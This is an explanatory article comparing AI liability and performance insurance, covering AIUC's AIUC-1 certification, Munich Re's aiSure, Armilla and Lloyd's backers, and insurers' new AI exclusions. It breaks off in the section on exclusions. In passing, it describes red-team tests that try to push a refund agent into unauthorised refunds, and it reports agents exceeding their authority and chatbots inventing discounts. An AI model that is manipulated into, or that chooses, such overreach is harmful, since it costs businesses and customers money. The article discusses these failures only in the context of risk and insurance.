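# AIUC and its rivals in AI insurance: Munich Re aiSure, Armilla, Lloyd's insurers and the spread of AI exclusions

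## What AIUC sells and what it claims insurance can do

AI insurance pays for losses that artificial intelligence systems cause, for example when a chatbot promises refunds its owner never authorised or a voice agent reads one customer's account details to another. The market is small and young, and sellers disagree about what the insurance should cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a Californian startup, sells certificates and insurance for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. Its founders argue that insurers can make AI safer faster than regulation can. The German insurance group Munich Re and the Lloyd's-backed firm Armilla sell rival products, while some other insurers are excluding AI from their ordinary business policies.

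### The insurance terms, in one policy

Suppose a company sells online shops a customer-service agent that answers questions and can issue refunds. The company pays an insurer a premium of $40,000 a year, and the insurer agrees to pay out up to a limit of $5 million. This is liability cover, which means the insurer pays legal costs and damages when a third party, probably one of the shops, brings a claim against the company. The policy does not cover sales the company loses because its agent is bad.

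Before selling the policy, the insurer has to decide whether to take the risk, at what price and on what conditions, which is called underwriting. Suppose the underwriter thinks that one such company in 200 will suffer a full $5 million loss in a given year. The expected loss is then $25,000, which leaves $15,000 of the $40,000 premium for expenses and profit. If the true rate is one in 50, the expected loss is $100,000, and the insurer loses an average of $60,000 a year on each policy before expenses. Long records of house fires keep underwriters from misjudging that risk by a factor of four. There are hardly any such records for AI agents, and most of what AIUC proposes is meant to make up for that.

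Often one firm sells a policy and another pays the claims. A managing general agent designs and sells policies for insurers, who supply the capital and bear most or all of the losses. Lloyd's of London is a marketplace of insurers, and a coverholder is a firm authorized to issue policies on their behalf. Armilla is a coverholder. *Affirmative AI Liability Insurance*, a newsletter item on its launch, lists Chaucer among the Lloyd's underwriters behind its policy.

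Our invented company probably already holds a general liability policy, and perhaps a cyber policy, with wording that predates AI agents. If that wording does not mention AI, the company may have silent AI cover, meaning possible cover that nobody planned. As the law firm Ropes & Gray explains in *Old policies for new technology*, the insurer then carries a risk it never priced. The policyholder may learn that the insurer disputes the cover only when it files a claim, or may never claim for a loss that the insurer would have had to pay. AIUC sells affirmative AI cover, which removes this doubt by expressly including losses caused by AI.

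### The company and its argument

Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang publicly launched AIUC in July 2025. Kvist, the chief executive, had joined the AI developer Anthropic in 2022 as its first product hire, according to *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025). Dattani had led insurance work as a partner at the consultancy McKinsey and then been chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Wang, the chief technology officer, had founded a consumer underwriting business. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, led a $15 million seed round. He had seen customers hesitate over GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, because of intellectual property risks, and had been looking for an AI insurance startup for a couple of years. The round valued the company at about $57 million, according to Preqin's investor-data profile, *Artificial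 Intelligence Underwriting Company*.

The evidence for a later raise is weaker. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026), a post by a Sydney governance adviser, put it at $40 million and cited an interview with Kvist on the Latent Space podcast. The figure is unconfirmed, and Neely's wording doesn't make clear whether it includes the seed round.

The three founders set out their case in an essay of July 2025, "Underwriting Superintelligence". Kvist and Dattani went through it again in a podcast episode, The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, whose host, Nathan Labenz, had invested in the seed round. The argument runs like this:

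1. An insurer that misprices a risk loses money, so an insurer that covers AI agents badly wants to know which agents are likely to fail.
2. It cannot take the vendor's word for that, so it demands an audit.
3. An auditor needs something to audit against, so somebody has to write down what good practice is. That is the standard.
4. Vendors that pass get cheaper insurance and win customers who would otherwise hesitate. More vendors then apply, and the insurers' money pays for better standards and audits.

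AIUC calls this loop the incentive flywheel. Dattani argues for it over regulation on the grounds that insurers who demand too much won't sell policies, while those who demand too little will have to pay the claims. Dattani presents this as a middle way between AI companies' voluntary promises and strict rules from above. Kvist told Goldman that such rules are "hard to get right" and that companies were already retreating from their promises.

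The loop depends on its first step, which is true of whoever pays the claims. We discuss later whether that includes AIUC.

Kvist said on the podcast that insurers have not priced AI risk into current policies because they do not know how. He expects AI to follow the path of computer risks in the 2000s, when insurers and customers fought in court over what old policies covered and cyber insurance then became a separate product. Dattani added that waiting for loss data will not work, since a policy built on historical data would be based on systems that predate large language models. Many losses also never reach insurers. Citing a study by the accountancy firm EY, he put AI losses at around a million dollars for large enterprises and at thousands or tens of thousands for smaller firms, which often write them off.

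AIUC instead uses red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack an agent to see how often it fails. Dattani calls the results a pool of synthetic data that insurers can feed into their pricing models. This is sensible, but the failure rate is only one part of a price. For the refund agent, an underwriter would also need to know how often real customers will attempt the trick and how much a successful attempt costs, neither of which red teaming measures.

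The founders rely heavily on four historical precedents. Trout, Dattani and Kvist write in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurer, the Philadelphia Contributionship, in 1752, when the city was full of tightly packed wooden houses. It encouraged building in brick and helped to improve firefighting equipment. On the podcast Kvist added that it wrote building codes and sent inspectors to check compliance. Around 1900, when electric wiring was starting fires, insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories, whose UL mark still appears on light bulbs. Car insurers pay for the crash ratings of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The fourth precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required American nuclear reactor operators to carry private insurance and capped their liability.

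These are good precedents for the claim that insurers can produce safety standards, but weaker ones for AIUC. The Contributionship was a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, so the people who set the fire rules also paid for the fires. Car insurers, who pay the claims, fund the crash ratings, and AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* credits the ratings' honesty to that arrangement. It also notes that nearly every US state requires car owners to carry insurance. Reactor operators must carry it too. Vendors of AI agents have no such general duty, so AIUC's version relies on customers to apply the pressure that the law applied for cars and reactors.

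AIUC's Kvist predicted to Goldman that the AI insurance market would reach $500 billion by 2030, making it bigger than cyber insurance. The size of that market depends heavily on whether the figure counts premiums or limits. At the invented policy's ratio of premium to limit, $500 billion of limits would bring in only $4 billion a year in premiums. The essay's targets are for cover, which suggests limits, and they include $25 billion of cover for model developers.

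### One agent's way to a certificate

To get all this, the maker of the refund agent first has to decide which agent the certificate will describe. Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, says companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, such as the one with the most sensitive data or the most freedom to make decisions. AIUC's own staff then work with the maker to find gaps in its policies, technical documents and safeguards. The whole process takes most companies four to eight weeks.

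AIUC included the text of the standard, AIUC-1, in its response to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, filed in July 2026 with the Financial Stability Board, the international body that monitors the financial system. The standard's July 2026 release has 51 live requirements in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. They range from preventing password leaks to naming the person who approves changes to the system. A few are optional, including two on human oversight: flagging high-risk outputs for human review and letting people intervene in real time.

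The filing includes an example that fits our agent, where the risk is an unauthorised refund. The vendor has to provide the configuration that restricts the agent to approved tools, the transaction limits, and records of the agent's tool use. It may add human approval for sensitive actions. A tester then tries to make the agent issue unauthorised refunds, open restricted data or make decisions outside its job. The report records the pass criteria, what went wrong, and whether the fix worked in a second test.

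Only six of the standard's 51 requirements call for outside testing every three months. They cover adversarial attacks, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, risks the customer defines, hallucinations (confident false statements) and the agent's use of tools. Stan (2026), in *Lovable's answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd's*, writes that third parties red-team all 51 every quarter, but vendors can meet many of the others with documents. For the two requirements on society, which concern cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse, a vendor must "implement or document guardrails", so it can comply by documenting guardrails without implementing them.

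Under the model AIUC describes in its filing, an accredited outside auditor assesses the vendor's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the material and issues the certificate. AIUC is therefore a third party to the vendor, but it is both tester and certifier. Audits are annual, with technical retests each quarter.

In the same filing, AIUC recommends that banks reassess the affected parts of a system after any material change, including a new model version or new system prompts, tools or permissions. The refund agent's maker could easily make all of those changes between two quarterly tests.

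### What the policies pay, and whose money it is

In February 2026 AIUC announced its first policy for a named customer, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), which summarizes an interview with Kvist, reports that the policy covers financial loss from hallucinations as well as data leakage, and that traditional insurers back it. Munich Re and Armilla were already selling cover for AI failures, so the policy is the "world's first" only in a narrow category.

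Lovable followed in August. Its product lets people build software by describing it, and Stan says 80% of its users have no technical training. Stan reports that it was the first coding agent platform with the certificate, though PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* describes the coding assistant Cursor as certified too. The certificate came with insurance through Lloyd's for customers who use the agent. Stan's article presents the certificate and insurance as aimed at the purchasing departments of large companies. That seems right, because a risk officer who cannot judge whether Lovable's code is safe can at least see that an insurer has agreed to pay if it is not.

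It is harder to find out how much the insurers have agreed to pay. At its launch AIUC claimed policies of up to $50 million with backing from "the world's most trusted insurers", as reported in Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. That is the maximum for the product. The limits that ElevenLabs and Lovable bought are not public, and neither are the premiums, the exclusions or the names of the insurers at Lloyd's. No public account describes a claim that AIUC's insurers have paid or refused. The lack of information about exclusions matters most, because a policy that covers hallucinations in general may still leave out, say, losses from a promise the vendor made in its own contract. A buyer who knows only that the agent is insured therefore knows little about which losses are covered. Neely sensibly tells company directors to ask who underwrites their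 AI vendors and what the exclusions are.

If the refund agent goes badly wrong, the insurers behind AIUC would pay most, and perhaps all, of the claim. The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) reports that AIUC partners with large insurance companies, which provide the policy. A single claim at the $50 million ceiling would be more than three times the seed round, and it would also exceed the unconfirmed $40 million. A startup of that size cannot carry such losses, and AIUC's position looks like that of a managing general agent.

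AIUC could still lose money if claims rise. Managing general agents often earn a commission that shrinks as claims increase, and insurers withdraw their capital from an agent whose policies lose them money. AIUC has not disclosed whether its commission depends on claims or whether it bears part of each risk itself.

### Zeltser's objections

The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser raises three problems in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The most serious one depends on how losses are split, which has not been disclosed.

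Zeltser first points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which one to certify, and which tools and data flows to include. AIUC has since offered a definition in its filing to the Financial Stability Board, roughly software that pursues a goal set by someone else and can choose and carry out actions with a degree of autonomy. This clarifies the term but does not help a shop that connects the certified refund agent to a payment system the auditor never saw. AIUC more or less concedes this in the same filing, where it says that a provider's certificates do not "by themselves demonstrate" that a particular use of the product is under proper control.

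Zeltser also worries that vendors choose their own auditors, because audit firms compete for repeat business. He has seen auditors' promises of "fast and easy" work damage the credibility of SOC 2, the security report that software vendors show to corporate customers. Vendors now have some room to shop around, since the British standards company BSI offers the same audit of operational controls as Schellman, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. But AIUC keeps control of the technical tests, so a lenient auditor could weaken the audit of operational controls more than the red teaming.

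Zeltser considers conflict of interest the most consequential objection to this arrangement. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. According to Schellman, it also helps the vendor find its gaps beforehand. Zeltser cites Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict at every step, and compares it with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings. The founders reply that selling insurance gives them the opposite incentive, because losses on certified agents would fall directly on AIUC.

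It is a good reply only if AIUC bears a real share of the losses. The insurers at Lloyd's do have money at stake and could insist on harder tests or withdraw, so the discipline may come from them instead. Outsiders cannot check whether they have done either. Even an insurer with its own money at stake learns slowly, because it collects the premium at the start of the year and a lawsuit can take several more years to settle.

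### Four claims to test

AIUC's thesis consists of four claims, some of which could be true while others are false. For example, companies might pay for an insured agent because its certificate meets their procurement requirements, even if insurance hasn't made the agent any safer.

1. Insurers can price AI failures. For this to hold, red-team results have to predict actual losses, and insurers have to go on selling the cover after they have paid some claims. A price on its own proves little, since the underwriter of the invented policy had one too.

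2. Buyers will pay for insured agents. In the week of AIUC's launch, Konrad (2025), in *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?*, found that startup founders had mixed reactions to the certificate. ElevenLabs and Lovable have since signed up. Zeltser thinks the clearest reason for a vendor to get certified is that its buyers ask for it, so the thing to look for is how many do.

3. Insurance makes agents safer. Kvist told Goldman in 2025 that agents which pass the audit could get better terms, as cars with airbags do. The discount has to be large enough to change what vendors build, and it has to outweigh moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once somebody else pays for the loss. Good evidence would be fewer incidents among certified agents than among similar uncertified ones.

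4. The model scales to catastrophic risk. On the podcast Kvist spoke of terrorists using AI to create new viruses, a danger that a $50 million policy does not begin to cover, and Labenz's notes to the episode accept that the market may be unable to insure the very largest risks. The founders themselves have turned to a different design for the companies that build the most advanced models. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose a mutual insurer that would put those companies' own money on the line, enforce standards among them and pool their safety research. That is much closer to Franklin's fire company than to the policy AIUC sold to ElevenLabs.

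## How Munich Re, Armilla and Lloyd's insurers cover AI failures

Munich Re sold its first AI policy in 2018, seven years before AIUC launched. That policy insured an anti-fraud model, and Munich Re sells its successors under the name aiSure. Most aiSure policies have a performance trigger, which means Munich Re pays if the model turns out to be less accurate than the parties agreed in advance. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this cover has "no legal liability element", so nobody has to sue or prove negligence. The company also sells aiSure policies against discrimination and copyright lawsuits, which are closer to ordinary liability cover.

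### How aiSure prices a missed target

The vendor first chooses a measure that its customers care about. Dennis Bertram, head of AI underwriting at the Bermuda-based insurer Mosaic, gives examples in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. A vendor might promise that its property valuation model will come within 10% of the final sale price, or that its fraud detector will catch at least 98% of fraudulent transactions.

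Munich Re then examines how the vendor built the model, whether the training data resemble the cases the model will handle, and how the vendor monitors and updates it. It estimates how likely the model is to fall short by comparing past predictions with what happened. In *Insuring AI*, a 2023 talk, Munich Re underwriter Prosiegel also lists stress tests and checks on how accuracy varies over time and across subsets of the data. A model whose accuracy swings between 88% and 99% is a worse risk than one that stays near 95%. The policy states the agreed threshold, and the same kind of data is later used to determine whether Munich Re owes anything.

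This largely avoids the shortage of loss records that insurers of AI agents face. A fraud model that has scored a million transactions has a long record of errors, even if nobody has ever filed an insurance claim over one.

Munich Re insures "the risk of errors above expectation", as Prosiegel puts it. For example, a vendor might guarantee 95% accuracy over 10,000 decisions, which allows 500 errors, but deliver 92%, which means 800. If each error costs $200, the 300 extra errors make an insured loss of $60,000 before any deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder bears. The insurer pays nothing toward the $100,000 cost of the first 500 errors.

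Bad luck can't explain a shortfall of that size. If the true accuracy is 95% and the errors are independent, the standard error is the square root of 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.2 percentage points. The model fell 3 points short, nearly 14 times as much. Unless the original test overstated the model's accuracy, conditions must have changed. Prosiegel distinguishes covariate shift, where the inputs change (for instance, when a shop starts selling in a new country), from concept drift, where the correct output for the same inputs changes (for instance, when fraudsters learn to imitate ordinary purchases).

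These changes are nearly all of the risk the insurer has to price. If the threshold is set exactly at the model's true accuracy, chance alone will cost the insurer an average of only about $1,700 per 10,000 decisions. The insurer can calculate that figure from the error rate, but it has to use judgment to estimate how likely these changes are.

### Vendors' guarantees and companies' own models

A vendor buys aiSure to back a promise to its customers. The German company TWAICE, for example, makes software that estimates the health of electric vehicle batteries, so manufacturers don't have to remove a battery and test it in a laboratory. Munich Re's Michael Berger told Carrier Management that if an estimate is off by more than 2%, TWAICE's customers receive eight times what they paid. The magazine adds "for the battery" in brackets, but eight times the price of TWAICE's service seems more likely.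 Either way, the payout is a fixed multiple of a price, so nobody has to calculate the loss from a wrong estimate.

A company can also insure a model that it uses itself, in which case the insurer pays the company. Munich Re's example for this cover, *aiSelf*, is a bank that replaces its human property valuers with its own AI. Munich Re reviews the model and pays the bank's losses if the AI makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. This test is much vaguer than 95% accuracy, because somebody has to decide what the human would have said.

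In February 2026, Munich Re also began offering aiSure through Mosaic. Mosaic's cyber underwriters sell the policy to AI vendors, with limits of up to 15 million in euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars, according to *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026). Munich Re supplies the technical analysis and works on the reinsurance side, which suggests that it bears part of Mosaic's losses. The two companies have not published how they split those losses. Outages and data breaches remain under the vendor's existing policies.

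Bertram told The Royal Gazette that there is already claims experience with this kind of cover, though in its early years it was "not branded as AI". He gave no figures, but no other seller of AI cover has said as much publicly about its claims.

### Why agents are harder to insure this way

A fraud-detection model performs one task thousands of times a day. Its owner usually learns within weeks whether an answer was right, and most errors cost similar amounts. Agents usually do more varied work, and their errors vary more in cost. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read its user's email, manage calendars, deploy code and run commands on the user's computer. A 95% accuracy rate is hard to define for such a system because nobody can list the right answers in advance. Deleting a company's customer records and booking the wrong meeting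 room would each count as one error, so an agent could exceed a 99% accuracy target and still ruin its owner financially.

The errors are not independent either. Once a customer finds a phrase that makes the refund agent pay out, the trick will keep working until somebody notices. The standard error in the invented example would then be far too small.

Munich Re says it will insure any type of model, including generative AI. An insurer could set a threshold for an agent with a narrow job, such as one that only sorts invoices. However, AIUC's Kvist told Fortune (2025) that agents make "a much bigger promise", to do the customer's work. An insurer would find it difficult to express that promise as a percentage.

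### Armilla's warranty

Armilla, founded in Toronto in 2020, also started by covering AI performance. It launched a warranty that refunded the buyer's license fee if an AI product missed its targets (Armilla, 2023). Swiss Re, Greenlight Re and Chaucer backed the warranty. An early customer, BUDDI AI, sells software that assigns billing codes to medical records. It promised hospitals that it would automatically code more than 70% of patient charts each month at 95% accuracy.

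The *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024) from the broker One80 Intermediaries capped the payout at the model's annual cost and set the premium at 3% to 5% of the subscription, with no deductible. For a model costing $100,000 a year, the buyer would pay $3,000 to $5,000 and could recover at most $100,000, however much harm the model did. Armilla's assessment cost another $10,000 to $20,000, although several buyers of the same model could rely on one assessment.

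The sample terms excluded adversarial attacks and vendor changes that altered the model's performance. They also excluded using the model with "missing, inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading data" compared with the data Armilla had tested. Read strictly, that last exclusion could rule out cover for some of the changed conditions that make a model fall from 95% to 92%, so a buyer would be wise to clarify it before paying.

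Later warranties could pay more. Armilla (2025) insured a loan model from MKIII, a lending platform for credit unions, and agreed to compensate verified losses if the model's accuracy fell below a tested threshold. Chaucer and Greenlight Re still back the warranty. Armilla also names Swiss Re in *AI Insurance Tailored to Your Needs*, but not in *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance*.

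Two of the backers, Greenlight Re and Chaucer, also own part of Armilla. They joined its C$4.5 million seed round, according to Torys' *Armilla AI C$4.5 million seeding funding* (2024). They profit if Armilla sells more policies, but they also pay if it tests badly, which gives them the financial stake in good testing that AIUC's critics want to see.

### Armilla's liability policy

Armilla designed both the warranty and a liability policy in 2023 while it was in the Lloyd's Lab, a ten-week program for new insurance products, according to Lloyd's (*Armilla AI*). Chaucer sponsored Armilla's application to become a coverholder. Chaucer (2025) announced the liability policy in April 2025, initially for American companies, to cover hallucinations, model drift (declining performance over time) and other departures from expected behavior.

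However, the insurers would pay for a lawsuit over an AI's mistake only if they also judged that the AI had performed below initial expectations, according to *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times article reposted by Armilla. A chatbot whose share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85% could qualify. In one earlier case, a tribunal made Air Canada honor a discount its chatbot had invented. Armilla said its policy would have covered the airline's loss if the chatbot was found to have performed worse than expected.

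Under that condition, the owner of a chatbot that has always invented a discount for one customer in a thousand could lose in court and still collect nothing, because the chatbot hasn't got any worse. Discrimination raises the same problem. *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* (Araullo, 2026) recounts the case of iTutorGroup, which paid $365,000 to settle a claim that its recruitment software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. A test for declining performance would miss software that consistently rejects older applicants.

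In January Armilla (2026) widened the policy. It now lists wrong decisions by agents, improper use of tools, leaks through a model's output, damage to other people's property, and investigations under AI laws. It is unclear how much of the 2025 trigger survives. In one example in Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*, a purchasing agent's order accuracy falls below a "Model Metric" set in the policy. In another, a retailer's chatbot quotes a nonexistent refund policy and the insurers pay the settlement, with no mention of a metric.

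Armilla assesses a system by combining a technical review with its own data on AI risks. It has tested models for accuracy, fairness and robustness, and by January 2026 it had done more than 500 evaluations. Its chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, said in the Financial Times article that the aim is to "get comfortable with its probability of degradation". Tom Graham of Chaucer said in the same article that his firm would turn down systems it thought too prone to breakdown. Reuters (2025) reported Armilla's claim that it can underwrite AI without years of claims data. The claim is easier to believe for MKIII's model, which draws on more than five million past loans, than for a new agent with no history.

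Armilla insures each policyholder for up to $25 million, but no more than $5 million for any one model. A company whose only AI system is a customer-service chatbot can therefore get at most $5 million of cover.

### How Vanguard AI divides a loss

Most companies that buy an AI policy already hold a cyber policy, and the two can overlap or leave a gap. Cyber policies typically cover security incidents and data breaches, and Ropes & Gray points out that a chatbot usually causes neither when it invents a fact. Technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in technology services, is a closer fit for such errors, but its wording often predates language models.

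In February 2026 Chaucer and Armilla began selling two policies together as Vanguard AI. Chaucer's policy pays for breaches, ransomware, outages and failures of technology services. Armilla's pays for wrong outputs, underperformance and the actions of AI agents when there has been no cyber event. Armilla (2026) gives the limits as $25 million or more for the AI policy and $10 million for the cyber and technology policy. Because the limits are separate, a lawsuit over a chatbot does not reduce the cover available for a ransomware attack.

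When one incident causes both kinds of loss, rules agreed in advance divide the claim "by harm". If an intruder took the refund agent offline for a day and also tampered with it so that it promised unauthorized refunds, Chaucer's policy would cover the business lost during the outage. Armilla's policy would seem to cover the customers' claims, but those claims also stem from a cyber event. The rules presumably settle which policy applies, but they are not public.

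Chaucer backs both policies, so it has less reason to shift a claim from one to the other than an insurer that backs only one. AXIS Capital and Convex, which also back Armilla's liability policy, may view a disputed claim differently.

### Who pays at Lloyd's

The insurers at Lloyd's are called syndicates. Several usually share a policy, and each owes only its own share of a claim, even if another doesn't pay. If three syndicates take 50%, 30% and 20% of a policy, they owe $2.5 million, $1.5 million and $1 million of a $5 million claim. Lloyd's keeps a central fund in case a member cannot pay. A buyer who knows only that a policy is "backed by Lloyd's" therefore has some assurance about the money behind it, but doesn't know which insurers will bear the loss or decide whether to dispute the claim.

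Armilla names its insurers, though not each one's share of the risk. Testudo, another Lloyd's coverholder, also names its insurers. It covers companies against claims over the output of generative AI, with a limit of $9.25 million, and Atrium lists Apollo, QBE and itself as the insurers. AIUC has not named the insurers behind Lovable's policy, which is harder to excuse when its rivals name theirs.

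### Other ways to sell the cover

CFC, a specialist insurance provider, thinks AI mostly speeds up risks that insurers already cover. In June CFC (2026) announced explicit AI wording for seven of its existing policies, and the update to its intellectual property policy followed in September (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). Piers Tuggey, Chaucer's head of cyber, would rather have a separate AI policy than stretch a cyber policy that was never priced for AI. CFC's approach leaves a buyer with fewer gaps between policies, while Chaucer's keeps AI claims from reducing the buyer's other cover.

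The insurer Beazley has added cover for companies that shut down their own malfunctioning AI before it does serious harm, according to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026). Without such cover, a company that would lose money by switching off a bad system has a reason to leave it running. Life Insurance International reports that Beazley has also drafted tighter limits on some AI-related claims.

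Harbor, a San Francisco startup that launched publicly in October 2026 with $10 million in seed funding, combines insurance with software that blocks AI agents' decisions that break the customer's rules. It reassesses an agent every time its model, tools or data change, according to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026). That would cover changes made between AIUC's quarterly tests, but Harbor has not announced an insurer or a coverage limit.

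Cowbell's trigger may fit agents best. From January 1, 2027, Cowbell will sell American businesses a policy triggered by an "AI Incident", according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). A single bad action is enough, such as an agent exceeding its authority or acting without a required approval. The policy can also cover the insured business's own losses, such as money that a manipulated agent paid to a fraudster. Cowbell will have to estimate how often such incidents happen without the long run of checked predictions that helps Munich Re.

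### AIUC beside Munich Re and Armilla

| | AIUC | aiSure | Armilla's warranty | Armilla's liability policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policyholder | Vendors of AI agents; Lovable's cover is for its customers | AI vendors, or companies using their own models | The model's buyer in the 2024 sample terms; now marketed to vendors | Companies that build or use AI |
| Trigger | Full terms not public; ElevenLabs' policy covers financial loss from hallucinations, and data leakage | Model misses an agreed measure | Product misses a target in its contract | Third-party claim after an AI failure; at least some cover depends on a set metric |
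| Assessment | AIUC-1 audit and quarterly technical tests | Review of development process and past predictions | Tests of accuracy, fairness and robustness | Technical review of each system |
| Source of capital | Insurers not named, some at Lloyd's | Munich Re; Mosaic for the joint product, with Munich Re on the reinsurance side | Chaucer and Greenlight Re; Swiss Re's current role unclear | Chaucer, AXIS Capital and Convex |
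| Published limit | Up to $50 million | Up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars through Mosaic | Model's annual cost in the 2024 sample terms | $25 million in total, $5 million per model |
| Public claims record | None | Mosaic reports claims experience, without figures | None | None |

AIUC's main novelty is its public standard, AIUC-1. Customers can read it to see what a certified vendor had to do, and they can compare certified vendors with each other. Armilla has offered a "Verified" badge since 2023 and now includes a certification with each liability policy. But it tailors its assessments to the model and its use, so two of its badges may not mean the same thing.

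The rest of AIUC's offer is fairly ordinary for this market. Munich Re and Armilla also test systems before insuring them, cover hallucinations, and tell vendors that insurance will help them close sales. AIUC does advertise the highest limit.

Munich Re and Armilla were both selling AI cover well before AIUC announced its "world's first" policy in February 2026. Armilla had also announced cover for AI agents' failures on January 21, so AIUC's claim is wrong even if limited to agents. AIUC can fairly say it sold the first policy tied to AIUC-1, its own standard.

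AIUC's rivals are no more careful about claiming to be first. Armilla's *Your AI product passed technical due diligence* says the company launched the first affirmative AI liability policy in April 2025. But the broker Gallagher's timeline, *The emerging AI liability market*, lists a London insurer's combined technology and product liability cover for life sciences companies in 2023, and AI additions to cyber policies in 2024. Armilla's claim may still hold if it means a standalone policy for AI in general. In June 2026 the managing general agent Mayflower and the insurer Hadron launched an affirmative AI liability program. *Mayflower and Hadron launch US dedicated affirmative AI liability program* (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026) calls it the first dedicated program of its kind in the United States, although Armilla had by then been selling to American companies for more than a year.

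## Why other insurers are excluding AI, and what that does to demand

While Munich Re and Armilla were selling policies for AI failures, some of the largest American insurers were asking state regulators for permission to stop covering such failures. An AI exclusion is wording that removes some or all AI losses from a policy that might otherwise pay for them. Insurers usually add it at renewal as an endorsement, a page that amends the standard policy.

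### One chatbot error, before and after

Suppose a shop's chatbot falsely tells a customer that a rival shop sells counterfeit handbags. The rival sues for defamation, and the first shop spends $100,000 on legal fees and $300,000 on a settlement. The first shop has a commercial general liability policy, the standard American policy against claims for injury and damage. Coverage A of the policy is for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B is for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The policy doesn't mention chatbots, so the insurer would probably pay the $400,000, less any deductible, much as it would if an employee had written the message.

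At the next renewal the insurer adds an exclusion for injury "arising out of" generative AI. If the chatbot makes the same mistake again, the shop will probably have to pay the whole $400,000 itself. The exclusion can apply even if the shop bought the chatbot from a software company, according to Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap*.

A general liability policy would probably never have paid for an unauthorized refund, because the refund loses somebody money but doesn't injure or defame anyone or damage property. The maker of a refund agent would rely on its errors and omissions policy instead. An AI exclusion in its general liability policy therefore gives that company little reason to buy from AIUC.

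### What the wordings remove

The exclusion in the example follows forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. Most American general liability insurers build on ISO's standard forms (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers have had the option to attach the new forms since January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, wrote its own exclusion, which it calls "absolute".

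| Wording | Policies it amends | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Verisk CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| Verisk CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| Verisk CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors and officers, errors and omissions, fiduciary liability | Losses arising out of almost any use of AI |

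Either of the first two forms would defeat the shop's defamation claim.

Verisk defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses such as text, images, audio, video or code. The Big "I", an association of independent insurance agents, reproduces the definition in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The definition clearly covers a chatbot but probably not a fraud detector that outputs a score, though an insurer could try to argue that the score is a "response".

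Berkley's definition removes that doubt. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* quotes it as including any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions. That includes fraud detectors, credit scores and arguably spam filters. The exclusion also applies to AI used "by any person or entity", and Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) adds that it applies when a policyholder fails to spot content that somebody else made with AI. Because even an "alleged" use is enough, a defendant could lose its cover over a plaintiff's weak assertion about AI, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

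The scope of "arising out of" in these exclusions is unsettled. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one estimate and nothing else on the job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply. Jones Day says that courts require exclusions to be clear and read them narrowly. Alana McMullin, a policyholder lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that no leading case had yet shown how courts would read the AI exclusions. A customer with some bargaining power can avoid the question by negotiating an exception for incidental use before signing.

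The next forms may matter more to AIUC. In July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for agentic AI, according to CSIS.

### Filed, approved and in use

The Financial Times reported on November 23, 2025 that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude liabilities from AI tools such as chatbots and agents. AIG told the newspaper that it "has no plans to implement" the exclusions "at this time", according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. The PYMNTS article includes no statement from Great American or Berkley about their plans, and Insurance Journal could not reach Berkley for comment in July 2026.

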